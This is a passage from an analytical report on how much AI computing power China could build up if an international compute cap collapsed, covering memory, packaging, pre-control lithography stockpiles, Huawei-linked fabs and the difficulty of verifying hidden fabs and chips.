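Training is less clear, because it processes many tokens at once, as prefill does, but also stores and rereads large amounts of intermediate data. Patel and colleagues' dismissal of slower memory may be too strong here. An H100, which AI companies have used to train many large models, does about 590 operations for each byte its memory can deliver, and a 950PR does a similar 625. A 950PR has roughly half the arithmetic and bandwidth of an H100, so a developer would have to link twice as many. Networking and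 software could make that difficult, but the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

An estimate of China's reserve should therefore count a 950PR at close to its H100e rating for prefill, and perhaps for much of training, but at only about 40 percent of a 950DT for decode. If China made only 950PRs, it would have trouble running models for large numbers of users and would want to save whatever HBM it had for that purpose.

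Epoch AI sees no sign of a wider move to non-HBM memory in Huawei's roadmap to 2029. However, the 960PR will have only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, so Huawei seems to want a cheaper version of each generation. After a breakout, it would have strong reason to make as many of these cheaper chips as SMIC's wafer supply allowed.

### Packaging

China is in a better position in packaging. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, which has given these firms experience and scale. Tongfu works with CXMT on stacking HBM. JCET has shown a package design for HBM3E with a bandwidth of 960 gigabytes a second per stack, though, as Mujtaba notes, it can't make the memory dies that would go inside. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory. Samsung, a market leader, licensed YMTC's bonding patents in 2025, which suggests that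 the technology is sound.

Chinese firms can also still buy most of the foreign equipment for this process. According to Epoch AI's survey, export controls don't cover the machines that bond wafers, place dies, cut wafers or check alignment, and they only lightly restrict wafer grinders. They do cover the machines that fill TSVs with copper and some of those that etch the holes. These controls hurt HBM more than Huawei's two-layer logic chips, because a stack of eight dies needs TSVs through nearly every die.

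Besi, the Dutch company that leads in machines for bonding individual dies, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, and Besi's machines have other uses, but the increase fits with Chinese firms preparing for large-scale advanced packaging. Chinese firms are also developing substitutes, and the toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

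Access to equipment doesn't guarantee good yields. If 80 percent of packages work now, raising that to 90 percent would increase Huawei's output by an eighth without using more wafers. But Huawei's roadmap relies on putting more silicon into each package. If a package had twice as many parts and each carried the same risk as today, the yield would fall from 80 to 64 percent. A government that needed chips quickly might do better to keep making the smaller chip, which wastes less memory when a package fails.

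## Chipmaking equipment bought before export controls

If a cap collapsed, Beijing could order SMIC to make fewer phone chips and CXMT to make less ordinary memory, but that would only change what their existing lines produce. To process more wafers, both firms would need more machines, and most of the best ones come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. If those countries stopped sales, Chinese output would be limited by the equipment already in China and whatever Chinese toolmakers could add.

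### Where Chinese fabs depend on foreign machines

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, five companies sell an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market, and Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with it mainly on older machines. Lam Research and Applied Materials, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in tools that etch wafers and deposit thin films on them. Tokyo Electron also makes the machines that coat a wafer with light-sensitive film before each exposure and develop the film afterwards. The American company KLA specialises in inspection.

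A 7nm-class line needs each type of tool in the right proportion. A scanner, which projects the pattern onto the wafer, can expose more than 200 wafers an hour, while an etching chamber typically holds one wafer at a time. If each etch takes two minutes, a scanner exposing 220 wafers an hour keeps seven or eight chambers busy. A fab with plenty of scanners can therefore still be badly short of other equipment, as SMIC was in late 2024.

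### What China bought from 2022 to 2025

China paid the five big toolmakers $38 billion in their 2024 financial years, two-thirds more than in 2022 and 39 percent of their combined revenue. The House Select Committee got these figures, which cover servicing as well as machines, from the companies, so they are more reliable than most numbers in this debate. China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue that year and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

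Some of the increase was not stockpiling. Several toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which let them ship Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. Lithography sales are harder to explain that way. China's share of ASML's immersion scanners, the DUV machines that project light through water, rose from 26 percent of units in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. The Dutch government restricted the three best models in late 2023. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, then fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The United States required a licence for that model only if it was going to certain advanced fabs.

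SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association, puts spending on chipmaking equipment in China at $49.3 billion in 2025, down 0.5 percent from 2024. SEMI's total is higher than the committee's partly because it covers the whole market, including smaller suppliers.

China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. The drop mostly reflects growth elsewhere, since applying those shares to the totals in ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives sales to China of about €8.9 billion and €8.1 billion, a fall of about a tenth. Sales to China seem to have fallen more sharply in 2026, when the country accounted for 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months. China's spending on chipmaking equipment of all kinds was still 7 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according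 to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*.

### Installed, stored and movable machines

The number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs more than doubled between the end of 2023 and late 2026, to 340 or more, according to one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The estimate can't include every lithography machine in the country, because about 247 of the 418 lithography systems ASML sold in 2024 (59 percent) went to China. It probably counts only immersion scanners, which are the ones that matter for 7nm-class chips.

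Most of these machines seem to be in use. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number running at more than 300, but both figures are too rough to infer from the difference how many are in storage. Nobody has published a count of stored machines. The best evidence that some exist is the admission by SMIC's co-chief executive that equipment the company bought early might not form working lines in 2026. Engineers would also need time to assemble a stored scanner, align it and match it to the rest of the line.

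Machines bought for older processes are probably a much larger reserve. An immersion scanner in a 28nm fab can also print 7nm-class layers, though the NXT:1980i does so less efficiently than newer models. The House Select Committee found that the US government licensed many exports to SMIC. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and the Commerce Department approved 110 and refused 22. The committee thinks these licences were very probably not for advanced equipment, but many etching, deposition and cleaning tools work on both old and new processes.

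Chipmakers can sometimes use equipment imported for older processes to make advanced chips without moving the equipment. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building makes advanced chips and is covered by the Entity List, while the other could import equipment for older processes. They infer from the layout that the buildings share machines, which is plausible, but they don't document it. American lawmakers also worry that companies buy tools for older fabs and then use them for advanced chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). After a breakout, China would have much less reason to hide such transfers.

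Using China's existing immersion scanners to make more AI chips would still reduce its production of other chips. Some of these scanners make 28nm chips for cars and consumer electronics, and China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28nm chips. Memory plants also need immersion scanners, so moving theirs to SMIC would worsen the memory shortage.

### From scanners to wafers

A scanner's contribution depends on how many times each wafer has to go through it:

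wafers per month = v × h × u × s ÷ p

where v is the number of wafers the scanner exposes in an hour, h the hours in a month, u the share of time it is fit to run, s the share of that time it spends on saleable wafers, and p the number of passes each wafer needs.

ASML rates a common version of its NXT:1980i immersion scanner at 275 wafers an hour. This estimate uses an average of 220, because difficult patterns need more careful alignment. It also assumes the scanner is fit to run 90 percent of the time and spends 85 percent of that time on saleable wafers, with the rest going to tests, rework and waiting. On these assumptions, the scanner completes about 121,000 wafer passes in a 720-hour month. SMIC doesn't publish how many immersion passes each wafer needs, but 35 is a reasonable assumption for a 7nm process without EUV. At that number, one scanner can support about 3,500 wafers a month.

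The table compares this with a slower line running a more complex process, and with the slower line if its scanners could run only half the time. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Case | Wafers an hour | Fit to run | On saleable wafers | Passes | Wafers a month per scanner | Scanners for 100,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature line | 220 | 90% | 85% | 35 | 3,500 | 29 |
| Slower, more complex line | 180 | 75% | 75% | 50 | 1,500 | 69 |
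| Same line with poor maintenance | 180 | 50% | 75% | 50 | 1,000 | 103 |

If China devoted a tenth of its 340 scanners to 7nm-class work, those 34 machines could support between 33,000 and 118,000 wafers a month. Even the lower figure is well above the roughly 20,000 a month that SMIC's 7nm lines probably made in early 2026. Lithography therefore seems unlikely to stop SMIC from doubling its output, so long as the scanners keep working.

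This is the capacity of the scanners alone, and a shortage of any other tool would leave them idle. The example also treats all scanners as interchangeable. Older models are worse at lining up successive passes, so SMIC would want its best machines for the finest layers. It might lose more dies to misalignment if it had to use older ones there.

A few scanners can still make a large difference. At the yields used earlier for Ascend 950 dies, one scanner in the middle row supports enough logic for roughly 67,000 to 175,000 H100e a year, if China has the memory to go with it.

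### How a stockpile loses value

Chipmaking machines need constant upkeep. ASML notes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter in work that requires nanometre accuracy. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines, carry out preventive maintenance and swap parts. The lasers that produce a scanner's light wear out, for example, and an engineer has to replace them. A scanner that misses a software update still works, but the fab loses fixes and improvements that would have raised its output.

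Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think that without this help, all the machines would be inoperable within a year. Patel and colleagues thought a ban on American technology in equipment sales and servicing could leave existing fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". The House Select Committee expects China's production of advanced chips to "grind to a halt" without the big toolmakers' products.

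ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would stop running if ASML left. Most of the engineers who service ASML's machines there are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. The fabs could hire them at higher pay, although ASML sends people from abroad for some specialised jobs. ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the machines would probably pass to a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the scanners apart to learn from them.

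Spare parts look like a bigger problem than staff. ASML's lasers come from its own subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply replacements, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many other parts. The optics would be harder to replace because only Carl Zeiss of Germany makes the lenses for ASML's machines.

China could stockpile several years of spare parts for much less than it paid for its scanners. ASML's annual service revenue from China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+. Across 300 scanners, that is at most $5 million per scanner each year, and probably less because the total includes work on simpler machines. It would be hard to predict which parts will fail and to get suppliers to sell unusually large quantities of them. Some parts also deteriorate in storage.

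Fabs could also strip some scanners for parts to keep others running. On the middle row's assumptions, a 7nm industry making 50,000 wafers a month would need about 34 scanners, so China could strip many of the rest if the models were similar enough and Beijing would accept losing the chips they make. A complete halt within a year is therefore hard to believe. A gradual loss of running time and accuracy seems much more likely, and the table's bottom row shows the possible effect.

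This decay would depend on whether the cap limited the use of chips or their production. Under a cap on use, the machines would wear but their operators would stay in practice. Idle machines would wear less under a production cap, but if it lasted five or ten years, the staff who knew their quirks would leave and suppliers might stop making parts for them.

### The American withdrawal of 2022

The US export rules of 7 October 2022 partly tested these predictions by barring Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, including by servicing machines already installed there. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam had stopped supporting equipment at the flash-memory maker YMTC and were pulling out their staff. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

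Lam's sales suffered, and its finance chief later said its Chinese flash-memory customer had been strong in 2022 and "went away in '23". But YMTC kept operating and has since started to equip a new fab. SMIC's N+2 chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, nearly a year after the withdrawal, and SMIC then moved on to N+3.

A complete cut-off would test Chinese fabs much more severely than the export controls introduced in 2022 did. Dutch and Japanese engineers stayed in the fabs after those controls began. Patel and colleagues reported that American toolmakers could also keep selling to advanced fabs from factories in countries such as Malaysia, as long as no Americans helped make, install or service the machines. The US government extended its controls to several of those countries in December 2024.

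The withdrawal of foreign engineers may have slowed new production lines more than it damaged existing ones. The House Select Committee says SMIC's advanced capacity has grown only to a limited extent since Washington put the company on the Entity List in 2020 and widened the controls in 2022. In a breakout, China could therefore probably maintain its output for a while without foreign engineers but would struggle to expand it quickly.

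### Chinese replacements

Chinese toolmakers had 6 percent of their home market in 2020 and 14 percent in 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Bernstein, a broker, puts their share at more than a quarter in 2026. These figures include sales for all processes, so they overstate how much of a 7nm-class line China could equip by itself.

| Step | Main foreign makers | Chinese makers | Position in late 2026 |
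|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Shanghai Aishengna | A few immersion scanners reported, with no proof of 7nm-class production |
| Etching | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura, SiCarrier | At or near the standard for advanced chips, but perhaps slower and in limited supply |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Naura, SiCarrier | Much as for etching |
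| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials | SiCarrier and smaller firms | Little public evidence of use on 7nm-class lines |

China is strongest in etching. Patel and colleagues expected AMEC, a Shanghai company, to take sales from Lam and Applied Materials in some mature types of etching tool regardless of US policy. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are good enough for advanced chips, but Chinese firms probably couldn't build enough of them quickly to replace Tokyo Electron's.

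Naura sells both kinds of tool. SiCarrier, a state-owned company close to Huawei, wants to replace foreign toolmakers at nearly every step of chipmaking and sought to raise $2.8 billion for one of its subsidiaries in 2025. Foreign machines help these firms catch up. Patel and colleagues say that engineers in many fabs set up a Chinese tool next to a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the results to calibrate the Chinese tool.

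Lithography remains the weakest step. SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) has long had an immersion scanner, the SSA/800-10W, but nobody had confirmed its use in production by April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. In 2025, SMIC was testing a prototype lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary.

More ambitious claims came in July 2026, when the Russian trade site CNews relayed a report by The Information that China had started series production of DUV scanners, with five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Shanghai Aishengna, a state company, leads the project with specialists from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The first buyers are to be SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

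Twenty-five scanners would matter for China's AI chip production, even though ASML sold 279 DUV systems in 2025. Even on the table's bottom row, they could support about 24,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's 7nm lines probably make now. But they may not be capable of 7nm-class work. A first-generation scanner might be good enough for 28nm chips and still align too poorly for the repeated exposures that 7nm-class chips need. It could still help indirectly by taking over work at an older fab and freeing an ASML machine for SMIC's advanced lines.

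### The EUV prototype

An EUV machine would help China more than extra DUV scanners would, because it could pattern in one pass what DUV scanners need several passes to do. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government was aiming for that by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

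Both dates look optimistic for volume production. Besides a light source, a scanner needs extremely precise mirrors, because lenses absorb EUV light, and it has to run reliably for months. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but commercial chips made with EUV didn't appear until 2019. China can learn from ASML's solutions and from people who worked on them, so it should be faster, but official targets have been a poor guide so far. The state's 2015 roadmap called for Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. In October 2025 the House Select Committee said China still had no commercially viable machine of either kind.

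Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made advanced lithography machines are unlikely before 2031. Until then, SMIC could print denser chips only by using more passes, but David Dai of Bernstein thinks China's chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. An estimate for a cap that failed before 2030 can leave out EUV. An estimate for a cap that lasted into the mid-2030s would need to include it, particularly if the cap allowed chipmaking research to continue.

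### The rules in 2026

ChinaTalk noted in June that American controls on chipmaking equipment had not changed in substance since December 2024. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, including models those companies could no longer sell there. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to try to end this servicing.

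The bill would ban sales of immersion scanners to anyone in China. Licences would also normally be refused for equipment, spare parts and repairs supplied to any fab or affiliate of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong or Huawei. An early version also banned a type of etching tool throughout China, but an amendment removed this, according to Tom's Hardware.

Under the US bill, allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version allows up to 90 days more. If allies didn't adopt such rules, the United States would apply its own restrictions to foreign machines that contain American technology. ChinaTalk points out that the wording leaves some important questions open, such as whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers.

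The bill was still pending in early December 2026. Its sponsors expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. If it became law at the end of the month, the allies' deadline would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the full extension. The Dutch foreign minister said in November that his government was focused on stopping it, and the European Commission also wants it withdrawn. In 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML could face punishment from either side.

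ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right. The timing of a servicing cutoff also matters, because the allies can threaten to withdraw servicing only while they still provide it. If they stopped in 2027 and a cap collapsed in 2032, Chinese fabs would have had five years to train engineers and find other sources of parts. The fabs would probably have fewer working scanners, but the allies would have little support left to withdraw. If servicing continued until the collapse, China would start with more scanners in good working order but could lose support for all of them at once.

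## Huawei-linked fabs and undeclared capacity

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that a group of fabs tied to Huawei, separate from SMIC and CXMT, would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Two years earlier it had bought almost nothing. Huawei denies running any such group. If these plants are producing AI chips in quantity, estimates of China's reserve based on SMIC alone are too low. The plants also pose a problem for anyone drafting a compute cap, because inspectors can only visit fabs they know about.

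### The companies linked to Huawei

According to a widely repeated count from South Korean media, relayed by DIGITIMES in May 2025, Huawei directly or indirectly controls seven chip companies that operate 11 fabs. Research centres could bring the total to 20 sites. The table covers six chipmakers that appear in reports about the group, plus the toolmaker SiCarrier.

| Company | What it makes or plans to make | Reported link to Huawei | On the US Entity List? |
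|---|---|---|---|
| SiCarrier | Chipmaking tools | Huawei allegedly created it | Since December 2024 |
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | Advanced logic | Hosts Huawei's chip research and pilot lines | Yes |
| Pengjin High-Tech | Gallium nitride chips | Allegedly under Huawei's control, with a site opposite PXW | Not in October 2024 |
| Pensun | Foundry services | Allegedly under Huawei's control, with a site next to SMIC | Since December 2024 |
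| SwaySure | DRAM | Reported partner in a new memory fab | Since December 2024 |
| SiEn (Qingdao) | Foundry services | Allegedly under Huawei's control | Since December 2024 |
| Dongguan Guangmao | Logic more advanced than 10nm (planned) | Press reports call it Huawei-linked | Unclear |

The sites almost certainly exist. Patel and colleagues published satellite images of PXW's plant, a cleanroom Pengjin was building across the street, and a new Pensun fab beside one of SMIC's. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) describes PXW, SwaySure and Pensun as little known but vital to China's plans.

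It is much less certain who controls the fabs. On paper they are separate companies, several with state backing. Patel and colleagues rely on a corporate family tree, which they call incomplete, and on earlier work by Nikkei, Bloomberg and the House Select Committee on the CCP. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), citing the Financial Times, said the ownership of three new plants meant to supply Huawei was uncertain and that Huawei denied planning its own fab. Huawei also denies that the 11-fab network exists, according to ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026).

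The amount of coverage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. DIGITIMES repeated two Korean outlets. ChinaTechNews relayed a trade publication that had drawn on press reports and analysts' posts. Most of the later coverage may be based on a handful of investigations from 2022 to 2024.

Huawei's denial could be accurate without refuting the main allegation. A company can send engineers to a fab, help develop its process and buy everything it makes without owning any shares in it. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei employees staff some of the new fabs, and that SiCarrier's new funding is helping to build them. According to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, Huawei has also given some technical help to Hua Hong, which doesn't appear on these lists.

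Ownership matters to American export controls because the Entity List names individual companies. PXW was on the list in October 2024, but Pengjin could still import nearly all the Western equipment needed for 7nm chips. Patel and colleagues thought this approach was bound to fail because registering a new company takes less time than listing one. They wanted Washington to treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable.

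SwaySure has the most ambitious reported plans. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, described a project in Shenzhen involving Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government. DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) gives its target as 140,000 wafers a month, 40 percent of the total capacity analysts expected CXMT to have at the end of 2026. In 2024, Patel and colleagues had credited SwaySure with a new type of stacked memory that would remove one of the main limits on AI hardware. SwaySure is building a 28nm line, which is a much more modest start. Tom's Hardware wrote in late 2026 that Huawei had an HBM programme but no memory fab, and warned that most information about planned memory fabs in China came from anonymous sources.

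### Whether these plants could match SMIC

In August 2025, the Financial Times' sources said that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more would follow in 2026. At full capacity, the three plants could surpass what SMIC's comparable lines were producing at the time. Two weeks later, Patel and colleagues cited a stronger version of the claim, in which Huawei's fabs would overtake SMIC altogether by 2026.

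The cautious version is much easier to satisfy because it compares what the plants could make when fully equipped to what SMIC was making in mid-2025, and it gives no date for reaching full capacity. If SMIC was then making about 20,000 7nm wafers a month, each of the three plants would need to make only about 7,000.

Huawei-linked fabs were probably adding very little to China's advanced chip output in early 2026, since SMIC alone could account for Nikkei's figure for the whole country. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) said in February that several Huawei-linked firms were expanding production of advanced chips or aiming to start it. PXW had become a base for research and test production, according to KrASIA, and Dongguan Guangmao was still aiming to make sub-10nm chips, according to TrendForce.

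Wccftech relayed a claim that at least five of the 11 fabs can make 7nm chips. A fab might fit that description with only a pilot line that produces a few hundred wafers a month. Five fabs in volume production would be hard to reconcile with the shortage in 2026, when 15 chip designers were competing for SMIC's 7nm wafers and Huawei admitted that it couldn't meet demand for the 950PR. The Ascend dies whose maker is publicly known came from TSMC or SMIC.

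By late 2026, the group probably had several large buildings, a lot of foreign equipment and some pilot production at 7nm. This could still matter in a breakout, because a fab with a finished cleanroom and installed tools is past the slowest part of construction. Three plants making 7,000 wafers a month each would roughly double China's 7nm output, but their engineers would first have to get the process working at a reasonable yield. SMIC took years to do this. The new plants might need less time because SMIC is collaborating with Huawei on process technology, according to Patel and colleagues.

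### Hidden owners, hidden uses and hidden plants

In reports about Huawei's fabs, "secret" can mean that a known plant has a hidden owner, that a known production line is doing work its operator hasn't reported, or that outsiders don't know the plant exists.

The evidence for hidden ownership is fairly strong, despite Huawei's denials. But hidden ownership is the least serious of these problems for a compute cap. Because the Chinese government would sign the agreement, a duty to declare every fab on Chinese territory would cover PXW whoever owned it. Auditors would need to list more plants than SMIC's, but they could compile much of that list from trade journals and satellite images.

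The evidence for hidden use is weaker. Pengjin and Pensun have sites close to companies on the Entity List, and Patel and colleagues suspect that the neighbours share machines, as they also suspect of SMIC's two linked buildings. They may be right, but the sites' locations can't show which wafers went through which tool.

The best-documented case of hidden use is Huawei's purchase of TSMC dies through Sophgo. TSMC had strong commercial and legal reasons to check who the dies were for, but it did not notice until after it had made them. An inspector who knew what a fab was producing might likewise not know where the chips would end up.

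Definitions can also obscure what a production line is doing. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT's 18nm memory process came under American controls in 2022. The following year, new rules changed how the process was measured, which put it just outside the limit even though CXMT had not altered it. CXMT also began calling it a 19nm process. A cap that identified AI-capable fabs by the name of their process could have the same problem.

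No public evidence shows that China has a hidden advanced fab. This is only mildly reassuring, since a well-hidden fab would leave no public evidence. The closest comparison may be the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, which stayed out of the press for most of a year. But a single laboratory machine is far easier to hide than a fab, and foreign governments may have known about the prototype before the press reported it.

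### How visible a fab is

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes undeclared machines inside a known fab from undeclared fabs, because they leave different signs. At a known fab, inspectors could compare the building with its plans and monitor what enters and leaves. To find an unknown fab, governments would look for construction with satellites and other intelligence tools.

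Construction is probably the clearest sign of an undeclared fab. An advanced fab takes years to build and equip, and it needs a very large cleanroom, water and chemical treatment plants, and a heavy-duty power supply. Private analysts found the Shenzhen sites in commercial satellite images, and intelligence agencies have better images. But China has many fabs that make older chips, and a 28nm fab looks much like a 7nm fab from above, so satellite images are better for finding a new plant than for determining what a known one makes.

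Electricity use is another sign of whether a fab is operating, because fabs run day and night. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and power monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Power use might fall less than at an idle data centre, though, because an owner who wanted to use the machines again would have to keep filtering and cooling the air around them.

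A small number of foreign suppliers have records of equipment deliveries, and their engineers often visit the machines afterwards. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated so that inspectors have fewer facilities to monitor. At a minimum, it recommends that chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept verification. That advice comes too late for China, which already has hundreds of scanners. Export restrictions have also given China a reason to build up SiCarrier and other domestic toolmakers, whose sales foreign governments can't easily see.

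A small fab would also need few immersion scanners, which are among the most closely watched machines. On the slower of the earlier scanner estimates, a line making 2,000 wafers a month would need only one or two. China has about 340, so a count would have to be accurate to within 1 percent to show that one or two were missing.

A secret logic fab's supplies would be harder to explain. At the yields used earlier, 2,000 logic wafers a month would provide enough dies for 92,000 to 240,000 H100e a year. Matching them with HBM at CXMT's present yields would take roughly 5,000 to 13,000 memory wafers a month, a large share of the 30,000 a month that SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to be starting by the end of 2026. A secret logic fab would therefore also need a secret memory fab, or it would leave an unexplained gap in CXMT's output. This check would work less well for chips that use LPDDR, because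 China makes so much of it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) conclude that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". They think international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. A fab needs hundreds of skilled staff, as well as builders, suppliers and repair crews, and any of them might reveal it. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing technicians and hardware vendors. They expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI.

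This seems too optimistic for China. An engineer at a secret state fab might share those worries and still be afraid to contact a foreign inspector. Scher and colleagues suggest that national leaders present reporting as a patriotic duty, but leaders who had ordered the fab built would present it as disloyal.

A secret fab as large as SMIC's 7nm plant seems very unlikely, while a small one is harder to rule out. In an open breakout, even a successful small fab would matter less than the known plants. SMIC could get five times as many AI dies as the small fab in this example by moving half of its 7nm wafers to AI chips.

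### Chips that nobody has located

Most work on hidden computing power concerns chips that already exist. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked which parts would fail first if violations came to require less computing power. They concluded that the weakest part was finding chips outside the monitored system.

Koopmanschap and Barten started from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house 15 percent of them, but it had looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search could trace many of the untraced chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat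 this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

This bound is very loose, because a chip without a known owner isn't necessarily hidden and the missing million probably belong to many different companies. The practical limit on hiding chips is the size below which outsiders would miss a data centre. Analysts can reliably use satellite images to identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e, because their cooling equipment is large and unusual for the size of the building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

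Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters of 10,000 H100e or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. If somebody is, they can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they say the largest would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The detection methods look for data centres in operation, so they would be much less useful for finding chips in storage, which a country could install after a cap collapsed.

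China already has many chips that don't appear in official trade records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into the country through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. The buyers evaded American export controls but may not have hidden the chips from Beijing, so if China signed a cap and wanted to comply, it could probably find and declare most of them. If it signed but didn't want to comply, foreign inspectors would have no reliable sales records to check its declaration against.

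Koopmanschap and Barten say covert fabs can't make frontier AI chips today because the plants would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for several years. Their wider case for tracking new chips relies on TSMC's dominance of advanced logic and packaging, ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, and the three foreign companies that make nearly all HBM. China's reserve is an attempt to do without all of these suppliers. A Chinese fab making 7nm-class Ascends would still be large and complex, but foreign suppliers would be less likely to notice it.

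### The covert project in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario includes a branch in which China cheats. It assumes that a covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That would be 0.25 percent of the world total, or 0.5 percent of the computing power used for AI research.

The range behind this assumption is wide. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States monitors it competently. With 200 million H100e worldwide, the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median estimate was 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of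 detection, three times the figure in the scenario. The 1.5 percent that Astral Codex Ten gives for chips that inspectors can't find is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range.

Plan A expects such a project to progress slowly, because computing power is one of the main drivers of AI progress. The plan is also designed to make cheating less useful. It relies more on growth in computing power than on better algorithms, because algorithms can leak to a covert project but a larger stock of monitored chips can't. By 2040, it expects improved lie detectors and privacy-preserving verification to show with high confidence that no covert project exists. Even without those technologies, it considers a project of this size very likely to be discovered, though with less confidence. Members of the team disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still describe their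 uncertainty as substantial.

The estimate covers chips diverted before the deal begins, but a hidden fab would add more every year. The small plant in the earlier example could supply dies for another 500,000 H100e in roughly two to five and a half years. Under Plan A this would hardly matter, because the world's monitored stock would be growing much faster.

The same chips would matter far more under a strict cap. The AI Futures Project accepts that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A, but that they might provide one if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry. For example, if an agreement held the world's stock at 10 million H100e, a covert project with 500,000 would have 5 percent, twenty times its share in the scenario.

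## Capping chip production or capping training

Whether an agreement caps training or chip production affects the world's total stock of chips, and therefore how much any hidden chips matter. It also determines what a country with its own fabs has left when the agreement ends.

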